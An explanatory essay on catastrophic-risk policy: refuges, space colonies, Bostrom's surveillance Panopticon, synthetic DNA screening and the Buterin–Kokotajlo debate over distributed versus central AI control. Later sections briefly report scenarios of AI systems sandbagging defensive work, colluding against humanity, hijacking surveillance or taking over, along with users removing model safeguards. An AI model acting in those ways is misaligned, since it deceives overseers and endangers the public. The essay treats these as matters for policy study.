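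Humanity also has refuges that nobody planned. Over 100 largely uncontacted peoples don't depend on the rest of the world's technology. To kill them all with a disease, an attacker might have to spray it from aircraft over their land or make one that animals could carry to them. If only one person in 10,000 survived a nuclear war, 820,000 people would remain. They would probably include many farmers and hunters, and would have far more tools and land than any bunker could hold.

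The case for refuges is stronger if the aim is to rebuild quickly. Beckstead accepts that isolated peoples might never create an industrial civilization, since Europe's industrial revolution may have depended on unusual ideas about science and trade. People in a refuge could have food, tools and skills in one place, while other survivors might be scattered and struggling to organize. Hanson suggested including real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in refuges, because 100 people can't support modern industry and would have to start again from simpler ways of living.

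In *Biodefense Shelters*, the blogger vaniver imagines a disease that kills everyone except isolated peoples, and measures a shelter's value by how much sooner civilization would recover. If a shelter sped up recovery by 5,000 years, and natural disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity each century, the shelter would reduce the risk of extinction by only about 0.5 percentage points. It would be worth much more if isolated peoples would otherwise never rebuild civilization.

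Beckstead's doubts are convincing for most of the disasters he considers, but mirror bacteria weaken his argument. *The four pillars* warns that they might spread around the world within several months. People in a remote forest would breathe them in too, since they would have no filters. Beckstead wrote about ten years before scientists publicized this danger. He suspected that biosecurity, nuclear security and tests of emergency food production would do more good than refuges, and most of the money still seems better spent on those. A few filtered, permanently staffed refuges would be a reasonable addition. Jebari compares the cost of one with that of a $2 billion submarine. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost less than 1 percent of the world's annual military spending.

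### Settling other planets

Elon Musk hopes to settle a million people on Mars as a backup for humanity. In February 2026 he said that his company SpaceX would first try to build a city on the Moon, because it could do so sooner. A settlement in space would share no air or soil with Earth, so a disaster on Earth would be less likely to destroy it than to destroy a second bunker.

A Moon colony would be useful as a backup only once it could survive without supplies from Earth. If it ran out of medicine or computer chips two years after the last rocket, it would fail too. Jebari estimates that a colony for 80 people would cost about $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run, and that the real cost could be two or three times as high. Those sums don't include the industry it would need to become self-sufficient. Nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in the Moon's weak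 gravity. Baum and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. People who can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them toward it. A rocky asteroid 100 meters wide arriving at 20 kilometers a second would release about 65 megatons, more than four times the yield of Castle Bravo. Deudney also expects separate worlds to become rivals. They might diverge culturally and eventually biologically, and they would have no government above them to prevent a war. Each could then fear a first strike by the other, which would be a new Type-2a vulnerability.

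This danger is distant, since a small settlement that relied on Earth for spare parts would have strong reasons to keep the peace. But such a settlement could not survive the loss of Earth. By the time it could, it might also be strong enough to threaten Earth. Its founders would therefore be wise to agree on rules for moving asteroids before anyone can move them.

Spreading to other stars would make it less likely that a local disaster kills everyone, but it could increase the risk of a disaster that spreads between stars and that nobody can escape, such as vacuum decay or machines that copy themselves and attack whatever they find. The risk could grow because each new settlement might start such a disaster. If 100 settlements each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of starting one in a given century, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.5 percent.

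### Would survivors meet the same technology again?

If civilization recovered, it would probably rediscover whatever had destroyed it. In Bostrom's story of the easily made bomb, people remember the method and pass it down, so the danger returns as soon as they can make glass and electricity again. Even if they forgot it, new physicists would find it. A pathogen might also survive in a freezer.

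Suppose a civilization has a 10 percent chance of getting past a dangerous technology safely. Without refuges, it gets one attempt. If refuges give it an 80 percent chance of recovering after each collapse, its chance of eventually succeeding is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36 percent. But this assumes that each attempt has a 10 percent chance independent of earlier failures. If the technology always destroys a society with weak policing and weak global governance, and the survivors rebuild that kind of society, every attempt fails and the refuges only delay permanent collapse.

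The second time, a world of ten million people would have only about ten members of the apocalyptic residual, if it makes up one person in a million. That could make the easy bomb survivable for a while, but not an easily made pathogen that could kill everybody. Industry might also return more slowly, because people have already used most of the easily reached coal and oil. Jebari would therefore stock refuges with solar panels and instructions for making basic goods.

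The survivors would also know what had happened, which might make them more willing to accept inspections or agree not to build certain technologies. A refuge could help by preserving an honest account of the disaster along with seeds and tools. But a detailed account could teach someone how to repeat the disaster, so the archivists would have to decide how much to leave out.

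## What would preventive policing require, and would it work?

Preventive policing against a Type-1 technology would require watching nearly everyone on Earth, nearly all the time, closely enough to stop an attack while someone was preparing it. It could plausibly stop most bombers, but probably not every release of a pathogen that could kill billions. It would also give whoever ran it unprecedented power to oppress people. Governments can avoid most of that risk by monitoring a few dangerous supplies instead, as the United States is starting to do with synthetic DNA, but this works only against threats they already know about.

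### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

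If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Only people who carry on after repeated warnings face arrest or another penalty. People may take the tag off only in places with good enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors also watch the officers for abuse.

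### Could the world afford it?

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion, so the total cost would be about $1.15 trillion a year. That is almost exactly 1 percent of world GDP, which is roughly $14,000 per person, and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

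The burden would fall hardest on poor countries. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the 58 low-income developing countries have 20 percent of the world's people but 4.5 percent of its output, even after adjusting for their lower prices. If every country paid the same amount per person, the cost as a share of output would be more than four times as high in these countries as in the world as a whole, so richer countries would probably have to pay on their behalf.

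The weaker part of the calculation is the $140, which is an assumption about future prices. It allows 1.6 cents per hour of watching to cover the tag, the network, the analysis and the staff. In 2025, analyzing an hour of video at one frame per second with Google's cheapest video-reading model cost roughly 4 to 11 cents, which is several times the whole budget. But prices have been falling quickly, and the software could analyze fewer frames while people were asleep.

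Staff costs depend on how often the software raises an alarm. If it sent each wearer's feed to an officer for ten minutes once a year, the world would need about 700,000 officers. If it did so once a week, the world would need about 36 million, and paying them $14,000 each would take more than 40 percent of the budget.

### A thousand innocent people for every plotter

Even a very accurate system would flag far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are rare. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are 8,200 worldwide. A system that catches 99 percent of them would find 8,118 and miss 82.

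| Share of innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 82 million | About 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 8.2 million | About 1,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 820,000 | About 100 |
| 0.001 percent | 82,000 | About 10 |

Bostrom thinks that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The third row shows how accurate a system would need to be to achieve that ratio. Imprisoning 820,000 people would be a terrible injustice but not impossible, since it would add about 7 percent to the world's prison population. At 0.1 percent, the 8.2 million prisoners would add about 70 percent. Many more mistakes would be tolerable if police only asked people to explain themselves.

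These percentages apply to the whole time the system runs, but it would assess people continuously. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each person each day, it would wrongly flag 31 percent of people at least once within a year. To keep that yearly share at 0.01 percent, it could wrongly flag someone only once per 3.65 million person-days.

Real systems come close to this on easy tasks. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police compared about three million passing faces with a watch list and reported ten false alerts, or about one in 300,000. But recognizing a known face is much easier than recognizing a plot. When New York tested weapon scanners in its subway in 2024, the scanners gave 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives but no guns.

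Human review catches many mistakes, but it can fail. In October 2025, an AI gun detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a teenager's bag of chips as a gun. Security staff canceled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation and asked for help, and police handcuffed the boy.

Bostrom suggests that 100 random citizens could review each anonymized feed and send it to the authorities if at least ten found it suspicious. Suppose each citizen has a 5 percent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 percent chance of suspecting a plotter. If they judge independently, they would send on about 3 percent of innocent people's feeds and nearly all of the plotters' feeds. But a well-disguised plot would look innocent to all 100.

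Catching 99 percent of plotters might be enough against the easy bomb. If each of the 82 missed plotters killed a million people, 1 percent of humanity would die, far below Bostrom's threshold, although the ruin of 82 cities could still wreck the world economy. Police would need to catch far more, 99.9987 percent, if plotters had a pathogen that could kill billions.

Catching a larger share of plotters also means more false alarms. Suppose the software gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of innocent people and plotters form two bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that one cutoff catches 99 percent of plotters and flags 0.01 percent of innocent people. Lowering it until it catches 99.9987 percent of plotters would flag about 3 percent of innocent people, or roughly 270 million.

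In another of Bostrom's variations, a government could reduce the cost and intrusion by making only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Tags for 8.2 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year. But the list would have to include almost every plotter, because nobody would be watching the ones it missed.

### Time to notice and time to act

Bostrom says success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from ordinary activities. He finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could already handle a considerable share of possible Type-1 vulnerabilities.

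Police are much more likely to detect an attack that takes longer to prepare. Suppose each hour of preparation gives the system an independent 50 percent chance of noticing. An attack that takes one hour to prepare gets through half the time, and one that takes 17 hours gets through about once in 131,000 attempts. But the chances are not independent if the plotter has found a routine that the system classifies as harmless.

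The easily made bomb would be hard to stop because someone could assemble it from everyday materials in minutes. Growing a pathogen takes longer and needs more unusual equipment, but it can look just like legitimate research because camera footage doesn't show a scientist's intent.

Encryption would not help a plotter much, because the tag would film the keyboard and the screen. Joining the police might help more. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilization, a force of 36 million officers would include about 36 such people, unless recruiters kept them out.

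### Why every country would have to take part

If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger everyone. If each of 195 countries had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping its system working, there would be only a 14 percent chance that all of them did. Plotters could also move to the countries with the weakest systems.

A country might refuse to adopt preventive policing, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, but says it would put the rest of the world in much greater danger. He therefore thinks some Type-1 vulnerabilities call for both preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make reluctant governments take part.

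He has a limited kind of power in mind. The police would need to stop only acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns, though they would need to do so very reliably. The world authority would need to settle only disputes that could otherwise end in devastation. But his argument doesn't require the authority to be democratic or fully legitimate. In theory, it could be a single superpower strong enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else.

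### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a clear danger to avoid building such a system unnecessarily, they may not have time to build it. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, while building a reliable system would take years.

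International agreement could take even longer. Throughout the Cold War, the superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Some governments might also deny that a new danger exists, and experts might be unable to explain it publicly without teaching people how to cause it.

Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. But unlike London's gunners, who improved by firing at real flying bombs, the system's operators would have had almost no practice on real plotters. They could stage mock plots, but nobody would know how well these matched a real one.

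Public support would probably come too late as well. Bostrom says that the will to act may never appear without ruined cities as proof, and with the pathogen the first proof could be the catastrophe itself. He also describes a slower route, in which people accept one convenient form of monitoring after another until little privacy remains. The system could then arise without anyone deciding to build it, but it would lack planned safeguards.

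### Turnkey totalitarianism

Once a system is on standby, it takes only someone willing to turn it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning about compulsory cameras in every home. For many years the authorities might use the cameras only with a warrant, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and any later government that panicked or turned malicious could use them. If a standby system added a 0.5 percent chance of tyranny each year, the added risk would reach 39 percent over a century.

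Bostrom replies that building it might still reduce the risk of tyranny, because a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but a government in a crisis could also take over the careful project and remove its safeguards.

Tyranny would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects, even if nobody died. It is hard to know whether a tyranny could last forever. East Germany's secret police had about 270,000 employees and informants, or one for every 60 citizens, and the regime still collapsed in 1989, so heavy surveillance doesn't guarantee a regime's survival. But East Germany collapsed partly because the Soviet Union declined to send troops and because people could escape through Hungary. A world government wouldn't depend on another state's support, and its citizens would have no other country to escape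 to.

Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. AI might remove that weakness too. Bostrom suggests that if AI police could crush any revolt and robots could do the work, a ruler might no longer need most of the population alive. He adds that such a ruler would often also have less reason to kill people, since power would be secure and wealth plentiful.

A tyranny doesn't have to be invulnerable to last a very long time. If it had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. At 0.01 percent a year, it would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least that long. Surveillance and world government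 would raise that chance more than any other changes, but they would also protect against the widest range of black balls.

Bostrom does not say whether the protection outweighs the drawbacks overall. The vulnerable world hypothesis is only one reason for preventive policing, and he thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the dangers because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he considers them minor.

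### Could safeguards keep the key out of the wrong hands?

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. Cryptography can already do some of this. For example, it can let police compare lists of the phones near several crime scenes and see only the numbers that appear on every list.

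A similar method could divide the key to the whole system among seven institutions, so that any five could unlock it together. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance of five or more becoming corrupt would be about one in 5,700. But a government that appointed all seven, or could threaten them, would be able to bypass this safeguard.

The safeguard also conflicts with the need for speed. If each institution has a 95 percent chance of answering an urgent request in time, fewer than the required five would do so in about one request in 270. To stop every pathogen attack, the system could fail only about once in 78,000 requests. Giving permission in advance would solve that problem but remove much of the protection against abuse.

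Even with cryptography, someone has to decide what counts as suspicious. Whoever updates the software could add union meetings or protests to the list of forbidden activities, and the system would look for them just as efficiently. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Even a perfect system might lead other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

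### Watching DNA instead of people

Narrower controls monitor the few things a particular attack needs. A false alarm usually leads to a delayed order or a phone call, so innocent people lose much less. Synthetic DNA is a good candidate for such controls because researchers buy most of it from specialized companies.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002 and that private groups developed software a few years later to help companies check orders. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for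 life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with government-tested software and report flagged orders. New benchtop machines must not run any job the software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

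As NTI points out, the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could revise it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't apply abroad or to the many benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford is unsure whether the agency responsible for the standards will get enough money (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

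Congress could close the largest domestic gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, also calls for mandatory screening. NTI wants Congress to merge the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in 2027. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty because the United States is such a large market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

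*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those did it well, 72 percent of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would make an attack harder and riskier, but 72 percent is far below 99.9987 percent.

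### Vetting scientists and limiting AI

Laboratory vetting is most useful soon after a discovery, when few people have the skill to misuse it. If 100,000 people have the skill and one person in a million would misuse it, the chance that the group includes at least one such person is about 10 percent. Vetting that kept out nine in ten such people would reduce the chance to 1 percent. American laboratories already have to assess staff who work with listed dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies check those people too. Bostrom notes that a plotter can look for a country with weaker rules, and that the checks concentrate on samples of microbes although information is becoming more important. Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

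Governments can also restrict the research itself. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the White House replaced rules based mainly on a list of pathogens with one based on what the research could lead to in July 2026. The new policy restricts work that could make pathogens more dangerous, along with some research abroad.

The number of people with the necessary skills may not stay small. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving more people abilities that once required a state program. AI companies can respond by leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data, blocking certain requests and checking who is asking. But users can remove many of a model's safeguards once a company has released it for anyone to download.

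The law mostly regulates how companies manage this risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. Neither sets a fixed limit on what a model may be able to do. A separate problem is that screening software may not recognize a harmful AI-designed protein that resembles nothing in its database. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The mark could help suppliers judge an order, but only if the design tool includes it.

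These controls are stronger together. If a plotter had to get past DNA screening, laboratory vetting and AI safeguards, and each independently stopped 90 percent of plotters, about eight of the 8,200 would succeed. That could still be far too many if one release were enough to destroy civilization. None of the three controls would slow down someone building a weapon that required only a pane of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

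## Is distributed defense safer than a central guard?

Distributed defense is safer when failures stay local, but if one failure anywhere could kill billions, a central guard is safer, provided it stays trustworthy. Bostrom and Buterin could agree about every filter, vaccine and sensor and still disagree about who should hold power. Much of the argument now concerns AI, because it could help people develop both the dangerous technologies and the defenses.

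### Why Buterin distrusts the center

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin objects to plans for saving the world that give a few people enormous, hidden power and rely on them to use it well. Even cruel empires used to have limited control, because rulers could not watch every village. He fears that AI could let a board of five control a whole country and leave opponents nowhere to regroup.

He also thinks free government is easier where defense is easy. Switzerland could leave much of its power to local governments partly because its mountains are hard to invade, while the open Eurasian steppe lacked that protection. But the example only partly supports his view, because Switzerland also has compulsory military service and requires shelter space for its residents, which suggests that even a decentralized country may need some compulsion to defend itself.

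Central authorities can also cause the danger. In *d/acc*, Buterin points out that governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. The second example is stronger, because the origin of Covid is still disputed and because people who all rely on one adviser will all repeat its mistakes.

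Vitalik Buterin argued for distributed defense most directly in *My response to AI 2027*, where he wrote that defense should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". To hunt down every attacker, a dominant power would have to watch the whole world. Its rivals would see the preparations as a threat and arm themselves. A hostile AI that broke into the surveillance system could use it to find the people resisting it, but would gain much less by breaking into one building's air filters.

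Buterin has recently applied this argument to AI companies. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had discussed a "Plan C" in which safety-minded laboratories would get ahead of developers they trusted less, then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, Buterin replied that a closed race would deepen mistrust, even among laboratories that care about safety. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he wants open access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight instead.

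### One guard or a hundred

Suppose the world has 100 regions, and any defense system has a 5 percent chance of failing. If one system protects everybody, there is a 5 percent chance that every region loses its protection. If each region has its own system and they fail independently, five regions lose their protection on average, and there is almost no chance that they all do. For a danger that stays local, separate systems are much safer for civilization as a whole.

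But there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one of the hundred fails. If a pathogen released in the region where it fails could kill people everywhere, a hundred separate police forces are far worse than one. Armor does better in this case, because air filters in one region still work against a disease that started in another.

### Why d/acc wants many people to have capable AI

Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic mainly when one developer gets so far ahead that nobody else can keep up. He therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He also wants people to have an AI on their own devices that works only for them and warns them about scams and manipulation. He does not think that publishing the most advanced AI is enough to make speeding up its development good.

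A balance of power among many rival AIs would need constant work. Buterin's experience with Ethereum made him doubt that they would stay evenly matched. At one point, more than 70 percent of the Ethereum network relied on the same program, and it took a deliberate campaign to bring the share below 45 percent. AI could be harder to balance if the strongest system can improve itself. Nielsen (2023) is also very skeptical in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, because in information businesses one winner often takes most of the market.

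More recently, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin has argued that every serious project should design ways from the start to stop power from concentrating within it. He cites Lido, a service that controls 24 percent of the currency people have pledged to help run Ethereum. He doesn't consider it a threat, because many independent operators do the work.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin ran nine social media polls asking his followers whether they would rather have highly advanced AI monopolized by one group or delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen notes that people who follow the co-founder of a decentralized currency would naturally dislike central control. The polls also compared a monopoly with a delay, so they provide little evidence about whether people want powerful AI to spread.

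### A switch that stops everyone

Buterin would also accept a temporary worldwide cut in computing power. His first choice for regulation is legal liability, which could fall on AI's users, the companies that offer it and its developers. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. But no company could pay for a billion deaths, and Buterin admits that liability does little to restrain armies.

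If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Every new industrial AI machine, but not ordinary laptops, would contain a chip that stopped it from running unless it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all the machines or none, so the bodies could not switch off a rival's computers and leave an ally's running.

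The three bodies could only stop everyone at once. They could not read anyone's messages or use the computers themselves, so the switch would be much less useful to a tyrant than a surveillance system, though it sounds like the kind of central power that Buterin distrusts. A body could still use it for blackmail, since any one of the three could halt the world's large AI systems. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 6 percent.

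A government might also secretly build machines without the chip, so the plan includes random inspections. Buterin expects armies to demand exemptions and thinks granting them could increase the risk, because military AI would keep advancing while everyone else stopped. He would rather limit everyone equally, and he rejects the idea that the United States should win the race and then force limits on China.

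The pause could only provide extra time. Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. He thinks a year of emergency work on defense could achieve as much as a century of complacent work, which seems optimistic for defenses that factories have to produce by the billion.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder measure in which AI companies would disclose how they use their computers and independent auditors would check the disclosures. In one example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computing to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 percent starting in January 2027 would delay a period of explosive AI progress by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up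 a more lasting measure.

### The case against spreading it

Anyone who thinks the world is vulnerable can answer that spreading a dangerous ability creates attackers, because a person in the apocalyptic residual is harmless without the means to do damage. The table is based on the assumptions that one person in a million would release a pathogen able to kill billions, that each such person tries once, and that the attempts are independent.

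| People with the ability | Expected attackers | Chance of catastrophe with no defense | If defenses stop 99 percent of attempts | If defenses stop 99.99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 percent | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| 1 million | 1 | 63 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100 percent | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| 8.2 billion | 8,200 | Almost 100 percent | Almost 100 percent | 56 percent |

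Suppose that giving the ability to a single guard carries a 10 percent risk of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny would be as bad as the pathogen. Sharing the ability among 1,000 people would then be much safer, even without any defense, but sharing it among 100 million would be safer only if defenses stopped about 99.9 percent of attempts. "Spreading AI" can therefore mean two very different policies. Having a few dozen competing laboratories might provide most of the balance that Buterin wants, whereas releasing a model that anyone can download gives its abilities to the whole world.

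Buterin's armor also protects only against dangers people have thought of, whereas a guard who watches people might notice a plot that uses a new method.

One careless country could also undo everyone else's caution, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one of them did.

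Buterin's best reply is that central control faces the same problem, because somebody would eventually build what a world government had forbidden unless it could detect every small group with enough computers. In *My techno-optimism*, he suggested banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring developers to publish the models that remained legal. This would avoid a monopoly, but someone would still have to enforce the ban.

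### Could a leading AI outrun everyone's defenses?

Like Buterin, Kokotajlo prefers to strengthen everyone's own defenses when possible, but he thinks those defenses may not be enough against superintelligent AI. He thinks the world might cope with some untrustworthy AIs as long as the most powerful ones were trustworthy. Buterin's plan to give everyone a loyal AI depends on somebody knowing how to make one, and in the ending of *AI 2027* that Buterin criticizes, nobody learns how in time.

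More competitors might not help either. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Suppose each of ten companies has a 30 percent chance of producing a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent if their chances are independent, but only 30 percent if all ten share the same flaws.

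Lukas Finnveden added that several hostile AIs might cooperate against humanity and split the gains. Another participant thought one of the AIs might do better by siding with people, who could offer it a larger share. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could not check or enforce such a deal with a much smarter AI.

Tom Davidson was more hopeful about catching an AI that held back on defense. He suggested that a company could ask human experts for their 50 best defensive projects and compare that list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, its developers would have a reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo expected the staff to disagree about whether an omission proved anything, especially if their leaders already trusted the AI. He accepted that this would change if the whole company was suspicious. The test takes little enough effort that companies might as well try it, but it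 can't reveal a danger that the human experts have also missed.

Kokotajlo does not want one company to rule the world, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI. He favors international control of AI development, which he compares to the UN Security Council. Another participant pointed out that any of the council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its decisions.

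### Who pays for safety?

Companies supply plenty of safety when their customers notice its absence. Airlines lose money quickly after a crash, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). But markets do much worse when the harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on people other than the customers, as with air pollution. Even a successful defense may not pay well. Nielsen thinks that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

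Fire safety shows that societies can pay for expensive protection. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, or over $900 per person. The money goes into things like safer materials and meeting the fire code, and nobody relies on making matches harmless. This supports Buterin's approach, except that fire codes are compulsory. Fires are also common enough that people remember why they need the codes, while a civilization-destroying plague might come without such reminders.

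The market also supplies most of the safety work that makes AI obey its users, because customers want it. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that this work can increase existential risk. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT much more polite, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build stronger AI. Even a perfectly obedient AI would make dangerous discoveries easier, and a group like Aum Shinrikyo could give it orders.

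Built-in safeguards may not prevent this. Nielsen cites a group led by Esvelt that spent only a few hundred dollars to make a publicly available language model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. He also doubts the main safeguard in Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. They published the model, so someone else could probably train it on those viruses.

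Nielsen recommends work that strengthens defenses and institutions outside the AI companies, which puts him close to Buterin. But he thinks d/acc does not deal with recipes for ruin, and the only sensible policy for those may be never to learn them. Preventing people from learning them probably requires some surveillance. He wants limits built into the surveillance technology so that nobody has to trust the authorities, but admits that nobody knows how to do this yet.

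### What would change their minds?

Both sides favor better air filters, earlier detection of outbreaks and slower progress toward the most dangerous capabilities. These measures can go ahead even if the two sides disagree about world government. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. Kokotajlo agrees with him that general hostility to open models is becoming riskier.

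Buterin's argument requires defenses that make attacks survivable, while Bostrom wants protection that would also work against weapons nobody has imagined. A large trial could test part of Buterin's claim. If measles still spread easily in a city that cleaned the air in nearly all of its schools, offices and buses, Buterin should lose confidence in his estimates. If outbreaks kept dying out, Bostrom's supporters should see less need for policing against airborne disease. But no trial could show that defenses will work against every future weapon, and one convincing recipe for ruin with no possible defense would be strong evidence for Bostrom.

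The amount of warning matters because defenses take years to install. Yudkowsky points out that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defenses. If governments fitted filters and stocked respirators after a minor scare, Buterin's plan would look much more realistic. For AI, a useful measure is how long competitors take to match the leader. Kokotajlo's objection would be weaker if that time stayed below three months and stronger if it grew.

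Buterin and Bostrom also disagree about whether individuals or rulers are the greater danger. Governments killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, far more than terrorists did. This supports Buterin's view that rulers are more dangerous, although terrorists may have killed fewer people only because they lacked the means. The new screening policy will require American suppliers to report suspicious DNA orders, and these reports could give a first rough idea of how many people try to get dangerous material. If serious attempts are common, Buterin should accept tighter limits on who can use the most capable AI. If governments that try to misuse surveillance systems keep finding ways around the technical safeguards, Bostrom's supporters should accept that a central guard is too dangerous to build except against a threat that nothing else can stop.
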